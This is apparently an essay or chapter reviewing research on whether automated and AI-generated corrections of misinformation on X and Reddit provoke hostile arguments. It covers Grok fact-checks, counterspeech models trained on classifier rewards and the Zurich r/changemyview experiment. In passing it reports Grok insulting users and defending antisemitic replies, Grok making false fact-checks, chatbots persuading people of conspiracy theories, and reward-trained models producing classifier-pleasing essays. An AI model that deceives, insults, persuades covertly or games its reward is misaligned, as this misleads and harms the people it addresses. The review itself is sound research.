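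People who received a reply were as likely as those who didn't to post another insult in the following week. Seven groups each received a different type of message, and their average number of insults ranged from 1.17 to 1.28, slightly above the 1.14 in the comparison group. The researchers conclude, more optimistically, that the replies caused no clear backlash and that appreciation worked best.

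The replies did seem to reduce insults from people who already insulted others often. The researchers' model multiplies a person's expected number of insults by 1.064 after a reply, and by a further 0.987 for each percentage point of their comments in the previous month that were insults. It therefore predicts about 6% more insults from people with no earlier insults, and fewer only from people whose insults made up more than about 5% of their comments. Appreciative replies followed a similar but stronger pattern, with about 32% more insults from people with no earlier insults and fewer only from those above roughly 5%. Most people who share misinformation probably don't insult others habitually, so they may be more like the people with no earlier insults.

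Longer conversations may not do better. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers had chatbots talk to people who had posted toxic comments on Reddit. Across 390 observations, people who had talked to a chatbot did not write significantly less toxic comments afterwards, on average (p = 0.476). The estimate leans slightly towards an improvement, but the experiment was too small to detect a modest one.

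### What each study measured

Raters can also like a reply that would have no effect on the person receiving it. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, tested 36 ways of generating replies to toxic comments in political communities on Reddit. They used a version of Llama 2 and varied its input, for example by adding the previous messages in the thread or ten of the person's earlier posts. Paid raters found some of the tailored replies more persuasive than generic ones, particularly those that used both the conversation and the person's history. Other ways of tailoring made the replies worse. Bär and colleagues gave their model only the hateful post, so better tailoring might have produced a better result on X. But the raters had not written the toxic comments and were not being criticised in public.

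The studies therefore measure the reactions of different people, at different moments.

| Outcome | Whose reaction it captures | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, slant and toxicity of retweets over 24 hours | The poster's, in what they pass on to followers | Mosleh and colleagues |
| Number of original posts over four weeks | The poster's, in general activity | Chuai and colleagues |
| Answering, liking or retweeting the correction, or deleting the post | The poster's, to the correction itself | Martel and colleagues (2025) |
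| Deletion of the post, and later hateful or toxic posts | The poster's, over two weeks | Bär and colleagues |
| Likes per view | Readers', to the original post | Podolak and colleagues |
| Replies per view | Readers' and the poster's, combined | Podolak and colleagues |
| Ratings of persuasiveness | Paid raters', to text addressed to someone else | Cima and colleagues |

A single reply can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Suppose a program answers the gene-therapy tweet politely and accurately. A few readers who would have liked the tweet scroll past, so the tweet's likes per view fall. The poster writes three angry answers, so its replies per view rise. The poster leaves the tweet up because deleting it would look like giving in, and retweets other people's attacks on vaccines for the rest of the evening. A paid rater who sees only the tweet and the reply calls the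 reply persuasive.

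## How one reply grows into an argument

Most corrective replies don't start an argument, because nobody answers them. For an argument to grow, the poster or a bystander has to write back, people have to stay involved, and somebody has to start arguing about the person who made the claim instead of the claim itself. Few researchers have followed corrections of misinformation through all these steps, so much of the evidence comes from news comments, Wikipedia and replies to hate speech.

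### The mood in the thread

When someone posts a correction, the thread already has a tone and its readers are in some mood. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) tested how both affected 667 people in the United States recruited through Mechanical Turk.

Participants first took a five-minute quiz. Some got easy questions, such as unscrambling "PAPHY", and averaged 11.2 right answers out of 15. Others got hard ones, such as "DEANYON", and averaged 1.9. Everyone then saw their score next to a supposed average of 8, so people with the hard quiz mostly believed they had done badly. Next, they read an article arguing that women should vote for Hillary Clinton and had to write at least one comment. The article already had three comments below it, which were either hostile or mild. Two raters who didn't know which group a comment came from judged whether each comment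 was trolling.

| | Mild earlier comments | Hostile earlier comments |
|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% trolling | 47% trolling |
| Hard quiz | 49% trolling | 68% trolling |

The 35% is high partly because the raters used a broad definition of trolling, which included sarcasm and irrelevant remarks, such as a comment that Ted Cruz might well become president. Participants also had to comment even if they had nothing to say. The increases are more informative, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. Failing a quiz and reading three nasty comments roughly doubled the share of trolling comments, even though the participants weren't selected for being trolls.

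A correction might affect a poster much as the hard quiz affected participants, since it also tells people they got something wrong, and does so in public, but nobody has tested this. The experiment had no group that saw an article without comments, so it can't show whether mild comments calm people or hostile ones provoke them. A polite correction avoids adding hostility to a thread, but the experiment doesn't show that it reduces the hostility already there.

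### What the first exchange gives away

In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) studied whether the first two comments of a conversation that starts civilly can be used to predict that it will later turn nasty. They used the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss changes to articles. Software searched for conversations that began civilly and later contained a personal attack by one of the first two speakers, and three people had to agree that the attack was real. The researchers paired each of these conversations with one from the same discussion page that stayed civil, which gave them 1,270 pairs, each with two conversations on roughly the same subject.

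Conversations that ended in an attack more often opened with a direct question, such as "Why's there no mention of it?", or with a sentence beginning with "you". Those that stayed civil more often opened with greetings, thanks or hedges. Opening comments that disputed facts were also somewhat more common in conversations that ended in an attack, but this difference was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. If the pattern is real, every corrective reply starts at a disadvantage however it is phrased, because it disputes a fact.

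The second speaker's wording mattered too. In 608 of the pairs, the person who later made the attack had started the conversation. The people who replied to these future attackers used "you" more often than their counterparts in civil conversations, which suggests that they pushed back. Someone who corrects a post on X is also replying to the person who started the conversation. "You are born to speak nothing but lies" starts with the warning sign "you", whereas MisinfoCorrect's "This is not true" is blunt but doesn't mention the poster.

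These cues are weak predictors. Given two conversations, one of which would end in an attack, a program that used only politeness and the type of opening comment picked the right one 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding toxicity scores raised this to 64.9%, and human readers were right 72% of the time. Forecasts would be much less useful on a real platform, where most conversations stay civil. If 50 of every 1,000 conversations end in an attack and a program classifies about 65% of each kind correctly, it would flag about 33 of the 50 and about 333 of the other 950, so only 9% of its flags would be correct.

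In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) had a language model write several possible continuations of a conversation and used the majority outcome as the forecast, which beat earlier methods. In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025) built a common test for forecasting programs that also measures how well they revise a forecast as a conversation goes on. A drafting tool could use a forecast to warn someone before they post a correction. But the Wikipedia study is correlational, and a "you" may be a sign of irritation that would have come out anyway, so deleting the word might change the forecast without affecting how the conversation goes.

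### Whether the poster comes back

The best count of how often posters return to a conversation concerns hate speech on Reddit. *Echoes of Discord* (Song, Perez and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,723 pairs of a hateful comment and a reply opposing it. In 33% of the pairs, the hateful commenter did not return to the conversation. In 47% they returned without posting more hate, and in 20% they returned and posted more. These figures overstate how often people return, because the researchers kept only replies that somebody had answered.

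A poster who returns "without hate" may still be unpleasant. The classifiers checked for attempts to vilify a person or group, so they might not have counted a sneer at the corrector as hate. The shares would probably also differ for misinformation, where a poster can return to defend a claim with supposed evidence.

Replies that brought the author back contained more negative words and more uses of "you", while replies with positive emotion more often ended the author's involvement. Among the authors who returned, the hateful ones had more often received replies with aggressive words and exclamations, and the others had more often received replies with respectful words. Replies that brought people back also contained more words expressing uncertainty, so hedging may keep a conversation civil, as it seemed to on Wikipedia, but also prolong it.

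### When bystanders join in

Cheng and colleagues also examined 16.5 million comments posted on CNN.com between December 2012 and August 2013. They used readers' flags on comments that broke the site's rules as a sign of trolling. They then measured how often readers flagged the fifth comment in a thread when its author had not commented there before. Readers flagged 2% of these comments when they had flagged none of the first four, 7% when they had flagged one, and 49% when they had flagged all four.

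Some subjects attract angry people from the start, which would produce the same pattern. To reduce this problem, Cheng and colleagues compared pairs of threads under the same article. Readers flagged 9.6% of other people's later comments when the opening comment had been flagged, and 5.9% when it hadn't. People with no flags in earlier discussions wrote 26% of flagged comments, so trolling wasn't confined to habitual offenders. A rude correction can therefore make bystanders more likely to be rude, even if the person it corrects never sees it.

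In *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021) analysed 1.18 million conversations that started with tweets by or mentioning five large American news outlets or candidates in the 2018 midterm elections. Toxic replies came more often from people who had no connection to the person they answered and shared few contacts with them. Conversations were less toxic when more of the participants followed one another. Toxic conversations also had more replies, longer chains of replies and more separate branches, but the study can't show whether busy threads leave more room for abuse or abuse draws more replies.

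The researchers could predict with about 60% accuracy whether a conversation would become more toxic from the shape of its first ten replies, even after accounting for how toxic those replies were. Someone correcting misinformation would therefore need to consider more than wording. A civil reply from a stranger in a fast-growing thread may be riskier than the same reply in a quiet thread among acquaintances.

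### Anger after a Community Note

A visible correction can also make bystanders angry at the poster. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,225,260 direct replies to 1,841 posts on X that eventually displayed a Community Note. It compares replies from the 16 hours before the note appeared, when people couldn't have read it, with replies from the 16 hours after. Emotions in the replies had been stable until the note appeared, so it is more likely that the note caused any sudden change.

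Software estimated the probability that each reply was angry, and the average rose from 0.154 to 0.174, an increase of 13.2%. If these scores were exact probabilities, 100 replies would contain about 17 angry ones instead of 15. Disgust rose by 4.7%. The researchers measured moral outrage, a reaction to behaviour that people consider wrong, by multiplying the anger and disgust scores. Outrage rose by 16%, but only by 0.003 from 0.019.

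The note's emotional tone made little difference to these reactions. Political posts drew more outrage than other posts both before and after the note, but outrage rose by about the same amount for both kinds. Readers apparently reacted more to learning that the post was misleading than to the note's wording. If corrective replies have a similar effect, even a polite one could make bystanders angry about the poster's behaviour.

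However, posts also gained 21.9% fewer replies after a note appeared than they otherwise would have, according to *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025). Together, the two results suggest that 100 replies with about 15 angry ones would become 78 replies with about 14 angry ones. The studies used different posts, so the small drop is uncertain, but notes probably don't increase the total amount of anger much. Corrective replies may not have this advantage, because in the Polish field experiment, tweets that the program answered drew more replies per view than tweets it left alone.

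### Whom the anger is aimed at

Bystanders telling off a poster and two users fighting each other are different problems, although both are hostile exchanges if they include personal attacks. To check the target of the outrage, Chuai and colleagues picked 100 posts at random and read the most outraged reply to each one after the note. All 100 replies were about the post or its author. They also found that only 0.6% of all replies written after a note mentioned Community Notes, and that outrage was lower in replies that mentioned other users. Among the more outraged replies, "you" was the most frequent word, and "stupid", "fake" and "dumb" were the most frequent adjectives.

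Although "fake" may describe a post, "stupid" often describes a person, so some of these replies were personal attacks on posters. The checks make it unlikely that most of the outrage came from the poster's supporters complaining about the note. They can't show whether notes start fights among bystanders, because Chuai and colleagues collected only direct replies to the post. If one bystander called the poster stupid and another called that bystander a sheep, the data would include only the first insult.

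A corrective reply gives people another target to attack. Caramancion sampled 50 corrections that people had written on X about subjects such as vaccines, election fraud and climate change. Within 24 hours, 36 (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack on the corrector. Attacks followed nine of the vaccine corrections and six of the climate change ones, though each subject had only ten.

Caramancion's 72% applies only to corrections that received a reply, because the study excluded the rest. *Corrective or Backfire* found that 13.6% of corrections received a reply. If 72% of those drew an attack, about 10 of every 100 corrections would. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different years and subjects, and both samples leave out many threads. It suggests that most corrections get no reply, but that those that do are quite likely to draw an attack.

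### A corrector who never answers back

An automated account can post one correction and then ignore any replies. An argument between two people can't continue if one of them stops responding, so staying silent might end exchanges sooner. No study seems to have tested this by having a program keep replying in some threads and stay silent in others.

Indirect evidence gives mild support for correcting someone once and not replying again. On CNN.com, readers flagged people returning to a thread more often than they flagged newcomers, however many earlier comments had been flagged. A corrector who replies only once adds no return comments. In the Wikipedia data, the first personal attack came after the fourth comment in 282 of the 1,270 pairs, or 22%. If two people take turns, the person who replied first also writes the fourth comment, so stopping after one reply would have prevented these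 late attacks. Many of the other attacks could still have happened, since an angry person can insult someone who has replied only once.

How much silence helps also depends on how eager people are to continue. Suppose each of two people answers the other with probability *q*, and nobody else joins in. After the correction, the expected number of further messages is

*q* + *q*² + *q*³ + … = *q* / (1 − *q*).

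If the corrector never answers, only the first term remains. When *q* is 0.5, this cuts the expected number of replies from 1 to 0.5. When *q* is 0.136, the share of corrections that got any answer in *Corrective or Backfire*, it cuts the number only from 0.157 to 0.136, because most exchanges would have ended anyway. The real reduction is probably larger, since someone who has answered once is more likely to answer again.

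If the corrector stops after one reply, bystanders can still attack the poster or one another. Stopping also leaves the poster's sincere questions and any further false claims unanswered. A user with a drafting tool can decide case by case whether to reply again. A summoned assistant such as Grok replies whenever somebody tags it, so it can be part of a long argument even though its own replies stay calm.

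### Different counts of the same argument

Researchers measure what follows a reply in several ways. The simplest is to count the uncivil comments or calculate their share of the total. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2023), in *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate*, thought this too crude when they studied replies to hate speech on Reddit. Five insults from five people seemed worse to them than five from one person, and one insult in a long civil discussion seemed less serious than one insult alone. Their incivility score is

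*S* = 0.8 · *U* − 0.2 · *C*.

To calculate *U*, Yu and colleagues take the square root of the number of uncivil comments each person wrote and add up the results. *C* is the same sum for civil comments. They found that the score matched people's judgements of which conversation was less civil more closely than simple counts did. They acknowledge that the choice of 0.8 is arbitrary. *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility* (2024) describes a broader measure that also gives separate weight to prosocial comments.

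Other researchers ignore most of the thread. Song, Perez and colleagues recorded only whether and how the original author responded, and Caramancion recorded only whether someone personally attacked the corrector within 24 hours.

These measures give different results for the following invented thread. Ana politely corrects the gene-therapy tweet. The poster thanks her and asks for a source, and she gives one. Ben, a bystander, calls the poster an idiot. Carl calls Ben a sheep, and Ben calls Carl a lunatic. Dee thanks Ana for the link. Thirty hours after the correction, Carl calls Ana a paid shill.

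| Measure | Result for Ana's reply |
|---|---|
| Uncivil comments after the correction | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Incivility score | 0.8 × 2.83 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.66 |
| Return of the poster | Yes, and civil |
| Personal attack on the corrector within 24 hours | None |

Anyone who tracked only the poster, or only attacks on Ana during the first day, would call her reply a success, even though it led to a fight between Ben and Carl in the same thread. The incivility score would have been worse, at 2.6, if four different people had written the four insults.

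The score is an imperfect guide for anyone who wants fewer arguments. A reply that nobody answers scores 0, and so does a reply that draws one insult and four civil comments, each from a different person. The second thread may be better for public debate than silence, but it also includes an insult.

### Training a program on what follows

The choice of measure matters more when it is used to train a program. MisinfoCorrect's rewards depended on the wording of its replies, whereas Hong, Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech*, trained a program on the conversation a reply was likely to cause.

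They trained two classifiers on Reddit threads in which somebody had replied to a hateful comment. Given the comment and the reply, one classifier predicts whether the conversation that follows will have low, medium or high incivility, as measured by Yu and colleagues' score. The other predicts whether the person who wrote the hateful comment will stay away, return with more hate or return without it.

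Llama 2 then wrote replies to hateful comments, and the classifiers' predictions set the reward. Low predicted incivility earned 2 points, medium 1 and high 0. In a separate version, a return without hate earned 2 points, no return 1 and a hateful return 0. The full reward was

*R* = *r* − β · KL,

where *r* is the number of points and KL measures how far the program's choice of words has moved from the original model's. The weight β sets the size of that penalty, which discourages the program from drifting into strange text that happens to please the classifier.

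The researchers compared these programs with simpler methods. The table gives the share of replies for which the classifiers predicted a good outcome.

| Source of the replies | Low incivility | Return without hate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, asked only for a reply | 23% | 18% |
| Llama 2, asked for a reply leading to low incivility | 54% | 49% |
| Same request, with the classifier choosing the best of ten | 86% | 55% |
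| Llama 2, rewarded for low incivility | 77% | 71% |
| Llama 2, rewarded for returns without hate | 67% | 62% |
| Paid crowd workers | 27% | 37% |

Just asking for a civil outcome more than doubled the share of replies with low predicted incivility. The program rewarded for low incivility also did better on returns without hate than the program trained for that goal.

All of these outcomes are predictions. Hong and colleagues did not post any replies, as they thought doing so would be difficult and "arguably unethical". The same classifiers supplied the rewards and graded the results, as they did for MisinfoCorrect. In earlier tests, classifiers of this kind were only moderately good at choosing which of two replies had led to the more civil conversation, with F1 scores between 0.66 and 0.75.

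Human judges favored the three methods in the opposite order to the classifier. Two graduate assistants read 50 replies from each method and decided whether each reply was likely to stop hate and encourage constructive conversation. They approved 54% of the replies that the classifier had chosen from ten, 72% of those from the program rewarded for low incivility, and 80% of those from a version of Llama 2 trained on replies by experts. The classifier had given the version trained on experts' replies 23%. Many of the replies chosen from ten were essays, letters or scripts that would look absurd under a post.

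Giving points when an author returns also rewards more conversation, including some that turns hostile. If one style of reply brings 60 of 100 authors back without hate and the other 40 back with more of it, it earns 120 points, while a style that makes all 100 go away earns 100. Hong and colleagues chose this scoring because they regard a return without hate as a sign that the person has changed their behaviour. A developer who wanted a misinformation corrector to cause fewer arguments would have to give silence more points, which would train the program to write replies that nobody wants to answer.

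## Whether it matters that a machine wrote the reply

The case for generated replies assumes that people react to a machine's correction as they would to the same words from a person. On X, they may react better. Caramancion compared the 50 human corrections with 50 that people made through Grok. Of the human corrections, 36 had drawn a personal attack on the corrector, while none of the Grok corrections had, a difference too large to be plausibly explained by chance. On topics other than vaccines and climate change, attacks followed eight of ten human corrections about election fraud, seven of ten about mass shootings that were supposedly staged, and six of ten about crime by immigrants.

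Caramancion suggests that tagging Grok makes a correction feel less like a personal challenge. The verdict comes from an outside system, and the user who tagged it can say they only asked. The poster still loses face, in Brown and Levinson's terms, because the verdict is public, but conceding to a chatbot may hurt less than conceding to a rival.

### How the count could reach zero

Caramancion collected posts making claims that fact-checkers had rejected, gathered the replies that corrected them, and drew ten human and ten Grok corrections at random for each subject. The random draw makes the sample fairer, but users chose for themselves whether to write a correction or tag Grok. People who tag Grok may be calmer than people who argue in their own words, or may tag it in quieter threads. Caramancion acknowledges that differences in tone, phrasing and audience could have contributed to the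 result.

The definition of a correction also differed between the two groups. A human correction had to dispute the claim, give facts against it or label it false. A Grok correction could be just a question asking Grok whether the post was true, as long as the user wanted a verdict and the thread was about misinformation. The comparison is therefore partly between telling someone they are wrong and asking whether they are right, which is milder whether a person or a machine answers.

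The rule that a correction needed at least one reply to enter the sample may matter most. When someone tags Grok, Grok's answer is a reply to that person, and the paper does not exclude it. A human correction therefore entered the sample only if somebody answered it, whereas a request to Grok could enter with no human response, which left nobody to make an attack.

A rough calculation shows how much this could distort the result. In the extreme case, Grok's own answer was enough to admit all 50 Grok corrections. If people attacked these at the rate estimated earlier for human corrections, about 10 in every 100, only about five would have drawn an attack. The chance of finding none would still be less than one in a hundred, so tagging Grok probably does protect the corrector to some extent. But it might prevent only five attacks in 50 corrections, not 36.

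Caramancion also counted only attacks on the user who made the correction, so a poster's insults to Grok would not appear in the figures. Someone might insult the user beneath Grok's answer instead of beneath the request, and the paper does not explain whether the count covered replies there. It does not mention a second person checking the coding, and whoever coded the replies could probably see which corrections involved Grok.

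Grok's posts may also attract less conversation. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from 182,707 threads involving Grok between March and October 2025. Leaving out the post that started each thread, they estimated that Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts in the same conversation. If attacks fell in proportion, 36 would become 22 or 23, still far from zero. The 37.5% may be too high, because a person's post that summons Grok automatically gets a reply from Grok.

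### What people ask Grok to do

Bobek and colleagues found harassment in 0.4% of requests to Grok. This was open abuse, such as asking it to "Define woke for this idiot". Another 12.5% of requests were debate, which included questions such as "Who is right?" and requests for supporting arguments.

A language model sorted these requests by purpose, and it may have missed some sarcasm. Wack and Warren looked specifically for insincere requests among 47,899 that asked Grok to check a post. Their model classified 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Many of these may be jokes, but "is this true?" can also be a way of publicly calling the poster a liar. A poster who takes it that way has been insulted by the person who asked, whatever Grok answers.

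People also bring Grok into arguments that have already started. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Grok in the Wild*, studied 41,735 interactions from August to November 2025. About half of them took place deeper in a thread than a direct reply to the opening post, and requests for fact-checks or for support in an argument were more common there. The researchers sorted the interactions by the role Grok played:

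| Role | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A user asks for information | 34.6% |
| Advocate | A user wants backing, often against another user | 19.4% |
| Adversary | Grok contradicts a user, who often argues with it | 12.2% |
| Truth arbiter | A user asks Grok to settle a disputed claim | 11.2% |

Grok is most likely to cause trouble between people when it acts as an advocate. The user has already taken a side and wants a machine with a reputation for knowing things to back them. Mei and colleagues saw other users in such threads treat Grok as an opponent when its answer supported someone else. Some people also asked Grok to reprimand a user for hate speech or other abuse, and it usually did. Caramancion's explanation depends on the poster seeing Grok as an outside system, which is harder when an opponent has openly called on it for support.

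Few people see Grok's replies. Half of those in the data from Mei and colleagues had 20 views or fewer after two days, and Bobek and colleagues found a median of 44. They also found that requests for verification came a median of six hours after the post. A late correction that few people see has fewer bystanders who might join in, which would reduce attacks even if readers felt the same about corrections from machines and from people.

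### Insults to the machine and from it

Mei and colleagues classified 7.9% of interactions as containing criticism of Grok's behaviour, and 78% of those also involved a debate with it. Some users dismissed Grok as serving Elon Musk, who owns X, while others thought the mainstream media controlled it, often after it had rejected a conspiracy theory. Conservatives' accounts were among the most likely to argue with it, although many people regard Grok as biased towards the right.

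Abuse aimed at a chatbot doesn't count as a hostile exchange, because its target isn't a person. If the abuse would otherwise have gone to a human corrector, using a chatbot spares that person. Bystanders still read it, though. Cheng and colleagues found that people wrote more trolling comments after reading hostile ones, but nobody seems to have tested whether reading insults to a chatbot has the same effect.

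Grok can also be rude. Migliarini and colleagues ran its replies through software that detects toxic language, which flagged 366 of them (0.09%), including 63 insults. One began "Yo, dipshit" and then explained that the evidence about a deleted Pentagon web page was genuine. The rude replies mostly came when a user had asked Grok to play a character or had sworn at it, in which case it sometimes copied the user's tone. The true rate may be higher, since X could have removed the worst replies before the researchers collected them.

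In July 2025 Grok's replies went well beyond bad language. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that when users criticised Grok's antisemitic replies, it defended them with lines such as "truth ain't always comfy". A program's tone depends on how its company configures it and what users ask of it. MisinfoCorrect wrote only one kind of reply, so it was safer in this respect than a general chatbot that follows instructions from strangers.

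### When the correction is wrong

A poster who is wrongly corrected has good reason to argue, and may have supporters who know the facts. Grok's accuracy therefore affects how many arguments it causes, regardless of the tone of its replies.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, examined about 1.67 million English-language requests for fact-checks that users made to Grok and Perplexity's chatbot between February and September 2025. They compared the answers on 100 posts with the ratings of professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. A later version of the paper, which Wack and Warren cite, covers 188 posts and reports much closer figures of 57.9% and 59.3%.

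The professionals disagreed with one another almost as often as they disagreed with Grok, so these percentages do not mean that Grok was wrong in more than 40% of cases. Many of these disagreements may be about how misleading a post is. Comparing the two chatbots gives a firmer minimum for serious errors. On 13.6% of the posts that both rated, one judged the claim true and the other false. At least one must have been badly wrong each time, so their average rate of serious errors on these posts was at least 6.8%.

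For the poster, the worst mistake is a "false" rating on a true post. Wack and Warren used Perplexity's model to check a sample of posts that Grok had already rated. Of the 178 posts that Grok had rated false and Perplexity could assess, Perplexity also rated 79.8% false and rated the other 36 or so accurate. If those 36 were accurate, about one in five of Grok's "false" ratings in this group was wrong. Perplexity's ratings can also be wrong, so the real share could be lower or higher.

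Grok is least reliable about breaking news, when people are most likely to be upset. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, lists false answers Grok gave about the Bondi Beach attack, the killing of Alex Pretti and American strikes on Iran, and notes that X's own head of product has publicly corrected it. In 2025, California governor Gavin Newsom posted real photos of National Guard troops sleeping on floors, and Grok wrongly told users that they dated from the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* quotes a user who replied "You're sharing fake photos", citing a screenshot of one of Grok's answers. That user might not have made the accusation without the chatbot.

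A machine's answer also doesn't necessarily end a dispute. The Quint, an Indian news site, describes an argument on X over education statistics for two states. One user got Grok to confirm the original claim, and another got the same answer from Perplexity. Other users then rephrased the question and got answers that undercut the claim, so each side could quote a machine. Users can't easily settle such disputes by checking the evidence, because Grok often doesn't give any. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of its answers named a source or included a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches.

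### Whose machine it is

Readers know which company makes Grok and who owns it. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues showed people fact-checks by Grok and Perplexity. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when the researchers revealed which chatbot had written them, reactions split along party lines for Grok and not for Perplexity. On X, users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats.

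People may not see a correction from a machine as neutral. A Democrat corrected by Grok may feel much as they would if a Republican had corrected them. Perplexity's replies might avoid this problem for now, but its users are already dividing by party too.

Studies of AI fact-checking in general also disagree about who responds to it. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two large online experiments run in the United States and Britain during the 2020 and 2022 news cycles. AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and often gave more weight to the reputation of the news source. Hegemann (2025) found in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* that AI fact-checks could do more than traditional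 methods to discourage Republicans from engaging with false posts.

The two findings are compatible, because people can choose not to share a post they still believe. The Colorado experiments also took place before most people had used a chatbot. According to USApp (2025), people in Hegemann's experiment saw fictional posts with randomly chosen fact-checks, profile pictures and levels of engagement. This design makes it a good test of how fact-checks affect readers. Neither study had anyone correct a participant's own post, so they provide little evidence about how a poster of either party would respond to a correction.

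### Conversations that people agreed to have

Chatbots look most promising for correcting misinformation when people talk to them in private. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discussed it with a chatbot. In the first experiment, participants' belief averaged 55 on a scale from 0 to 100 at the start, and it fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against the theory.

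Participants also wrote a mock social media post, and those whose chatbot had argued against the theory wrote substantially more accurate ones. Nearly the opposite happened in the 2021 Twitter experiment, where people retweeted slightly worse material after a stranger corrected them in public.

Participants did not seem to mind being contradicted. On a scale from −2 ("adversarial") to 2 ("collaborative"), they gave the chatbot that argued against their theory an average of 0.41. They rated one that argued for the theory higher, at 0.83.

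The same method can spread conspiracy theories. When the researchers told the chatbot to argue for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points, and people rated its arguments as stronger. In a later experiment, telling the chatbot to use only accurate information cut the rise to 4.6 points, while the chatbot that argued against the theories remained about as effective as before. A patient and friendly manner evidently helps a chatbot persuade people whether or not it is right.

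Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested the method while emotions were high. They recruited people who held conspiratorial views about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) or the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). Within 11 days of each event, some discussed their theory with a chatbot, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked to a chatbot about an unrelated subject. Belief in the theory fell about seven points more among those who discussed it than among those who talked about something else. The effect did not reliably differ by political party.

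The conversation also beat the list of facts, by 5.6 points after the Trump attack and 6.5 after Kirk's death. This matters for corrective replies because a single reply under a post resembles the list more than the conversation. In a conversation, the chatbot could ask what had made the person suspicious and respond to the answer. After the Trump attack, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, it relied less on facts than chatbots usually do in such conversations, and more on questions and arguments for waiting until more was known.

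The setting probably explains much of the good temper. These people had joined a study and chosen to describe their doubts, and they could change their minds without followers watching. None of this is true of a poster who is corrected on X. When someone tags Grok for a correction, that person has invited the reply, but the poster usually has not. The exception is someone who tags Grok to ask about a claim they are unsure of, for whom an answer on X may work much like a short private conversation.

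### When readers learn that a machine wrote it

Readers often won't notice that a program wrote a reply posted under a person's name. Mei and colleagues cite an experiment in a simulated social network where participants correctly identified accounts run by language models only about 42% of the time.

Knowing that a machine wrote a reply seems to make little difference to whether it changes people's beliefs, and people seem to be persuaded mostly by the facts. Bobek and colleagues cite research in which fact-checks were no less persuasive when people knew AI was involved. Costello, Rabb and colleagues cite another study in which conversations with a chatbot worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

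Knowing that a machine wrote a reply changes what people think of its polite parts. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers who learned that AI had helped write a text complained about its sincerity, and 71 of their comments concerned a loss of human touch. Some felt that AI was the wrong tool for messages with high emotional stakes. The language model that wrote "I can't even begin to imagine the pain your loss has caused you" for Russo and colleagues' collection cannot imagine such pain.

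*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) suggests that the effect of disclosing AI help depends on the kind of message. About 280 people each read a message in which the sender bragged, thanked, apologised or blamed somebody, and half of them saw a label stating that AI had helped to write it. Overall, the label made the sender seem less warm. But it made no significant difference when the sender bragged or blamed somebody (for blame, the average warmth rating was 4.22 with the label and 4.08 without), so the loss of warmth must have come from the thanks and apologies. With about 35 people for each combination, the experiment could have missed small effects.

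A corrective reply is somewhat like blame, and the courtesies around it are somewhat like thanks and apologies. If the result carries over, readers who learn that a machine wrote a correction will discount "Sorry to see you think in this way" more than "This is not true." Politeness would then count for less, and the accusation might hurt no more than before. The paper's explanation is that readers learn less about the sender's moral character from a message labelled as AI-assisted. That is compatible with Caramancion's idea that a correction through Grok feels less personal, although it also means that the sender gets less credit for being kind.

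Even if Caramancion's result is sound, it therefore can't support the use of drafting tools. Any protection Grok gives its users comes from readers knowing that a machine is answering. A generated reply posted under a human name loses that protection and has only the benefit of its wording. The same was true in Bär and colleagues' hate-speech experiment, where the replies came from accounts that looked like ordinary people's.

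### The r/changemyview experiment

The clearest example of hidden machine authorship being exposed is an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran 34 accounts that posted more than 1,500 AI-generated comments without disclosing that AI wrote them. To tailor the comments, a program guessed each recipient's gender, age, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the comments.

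The forum's members had asked strangers to contradict them, so they lacked the usual reason to resent a correction. The anger came after the experiment ended. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told everyone else on 26 April. The moderators complained to the university, Reddit's chief legal officer threatened legal action, and the researchers gave up their plan to publish the results.

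It is hard to know how much of this anger was about machines. The researchers had also profiled people and experimented on them without their consent, and either would have caused an outcry even if humans had written every comment. A polite automated account that corrects claims about vaccines without profiling anyone would give people less to resent.

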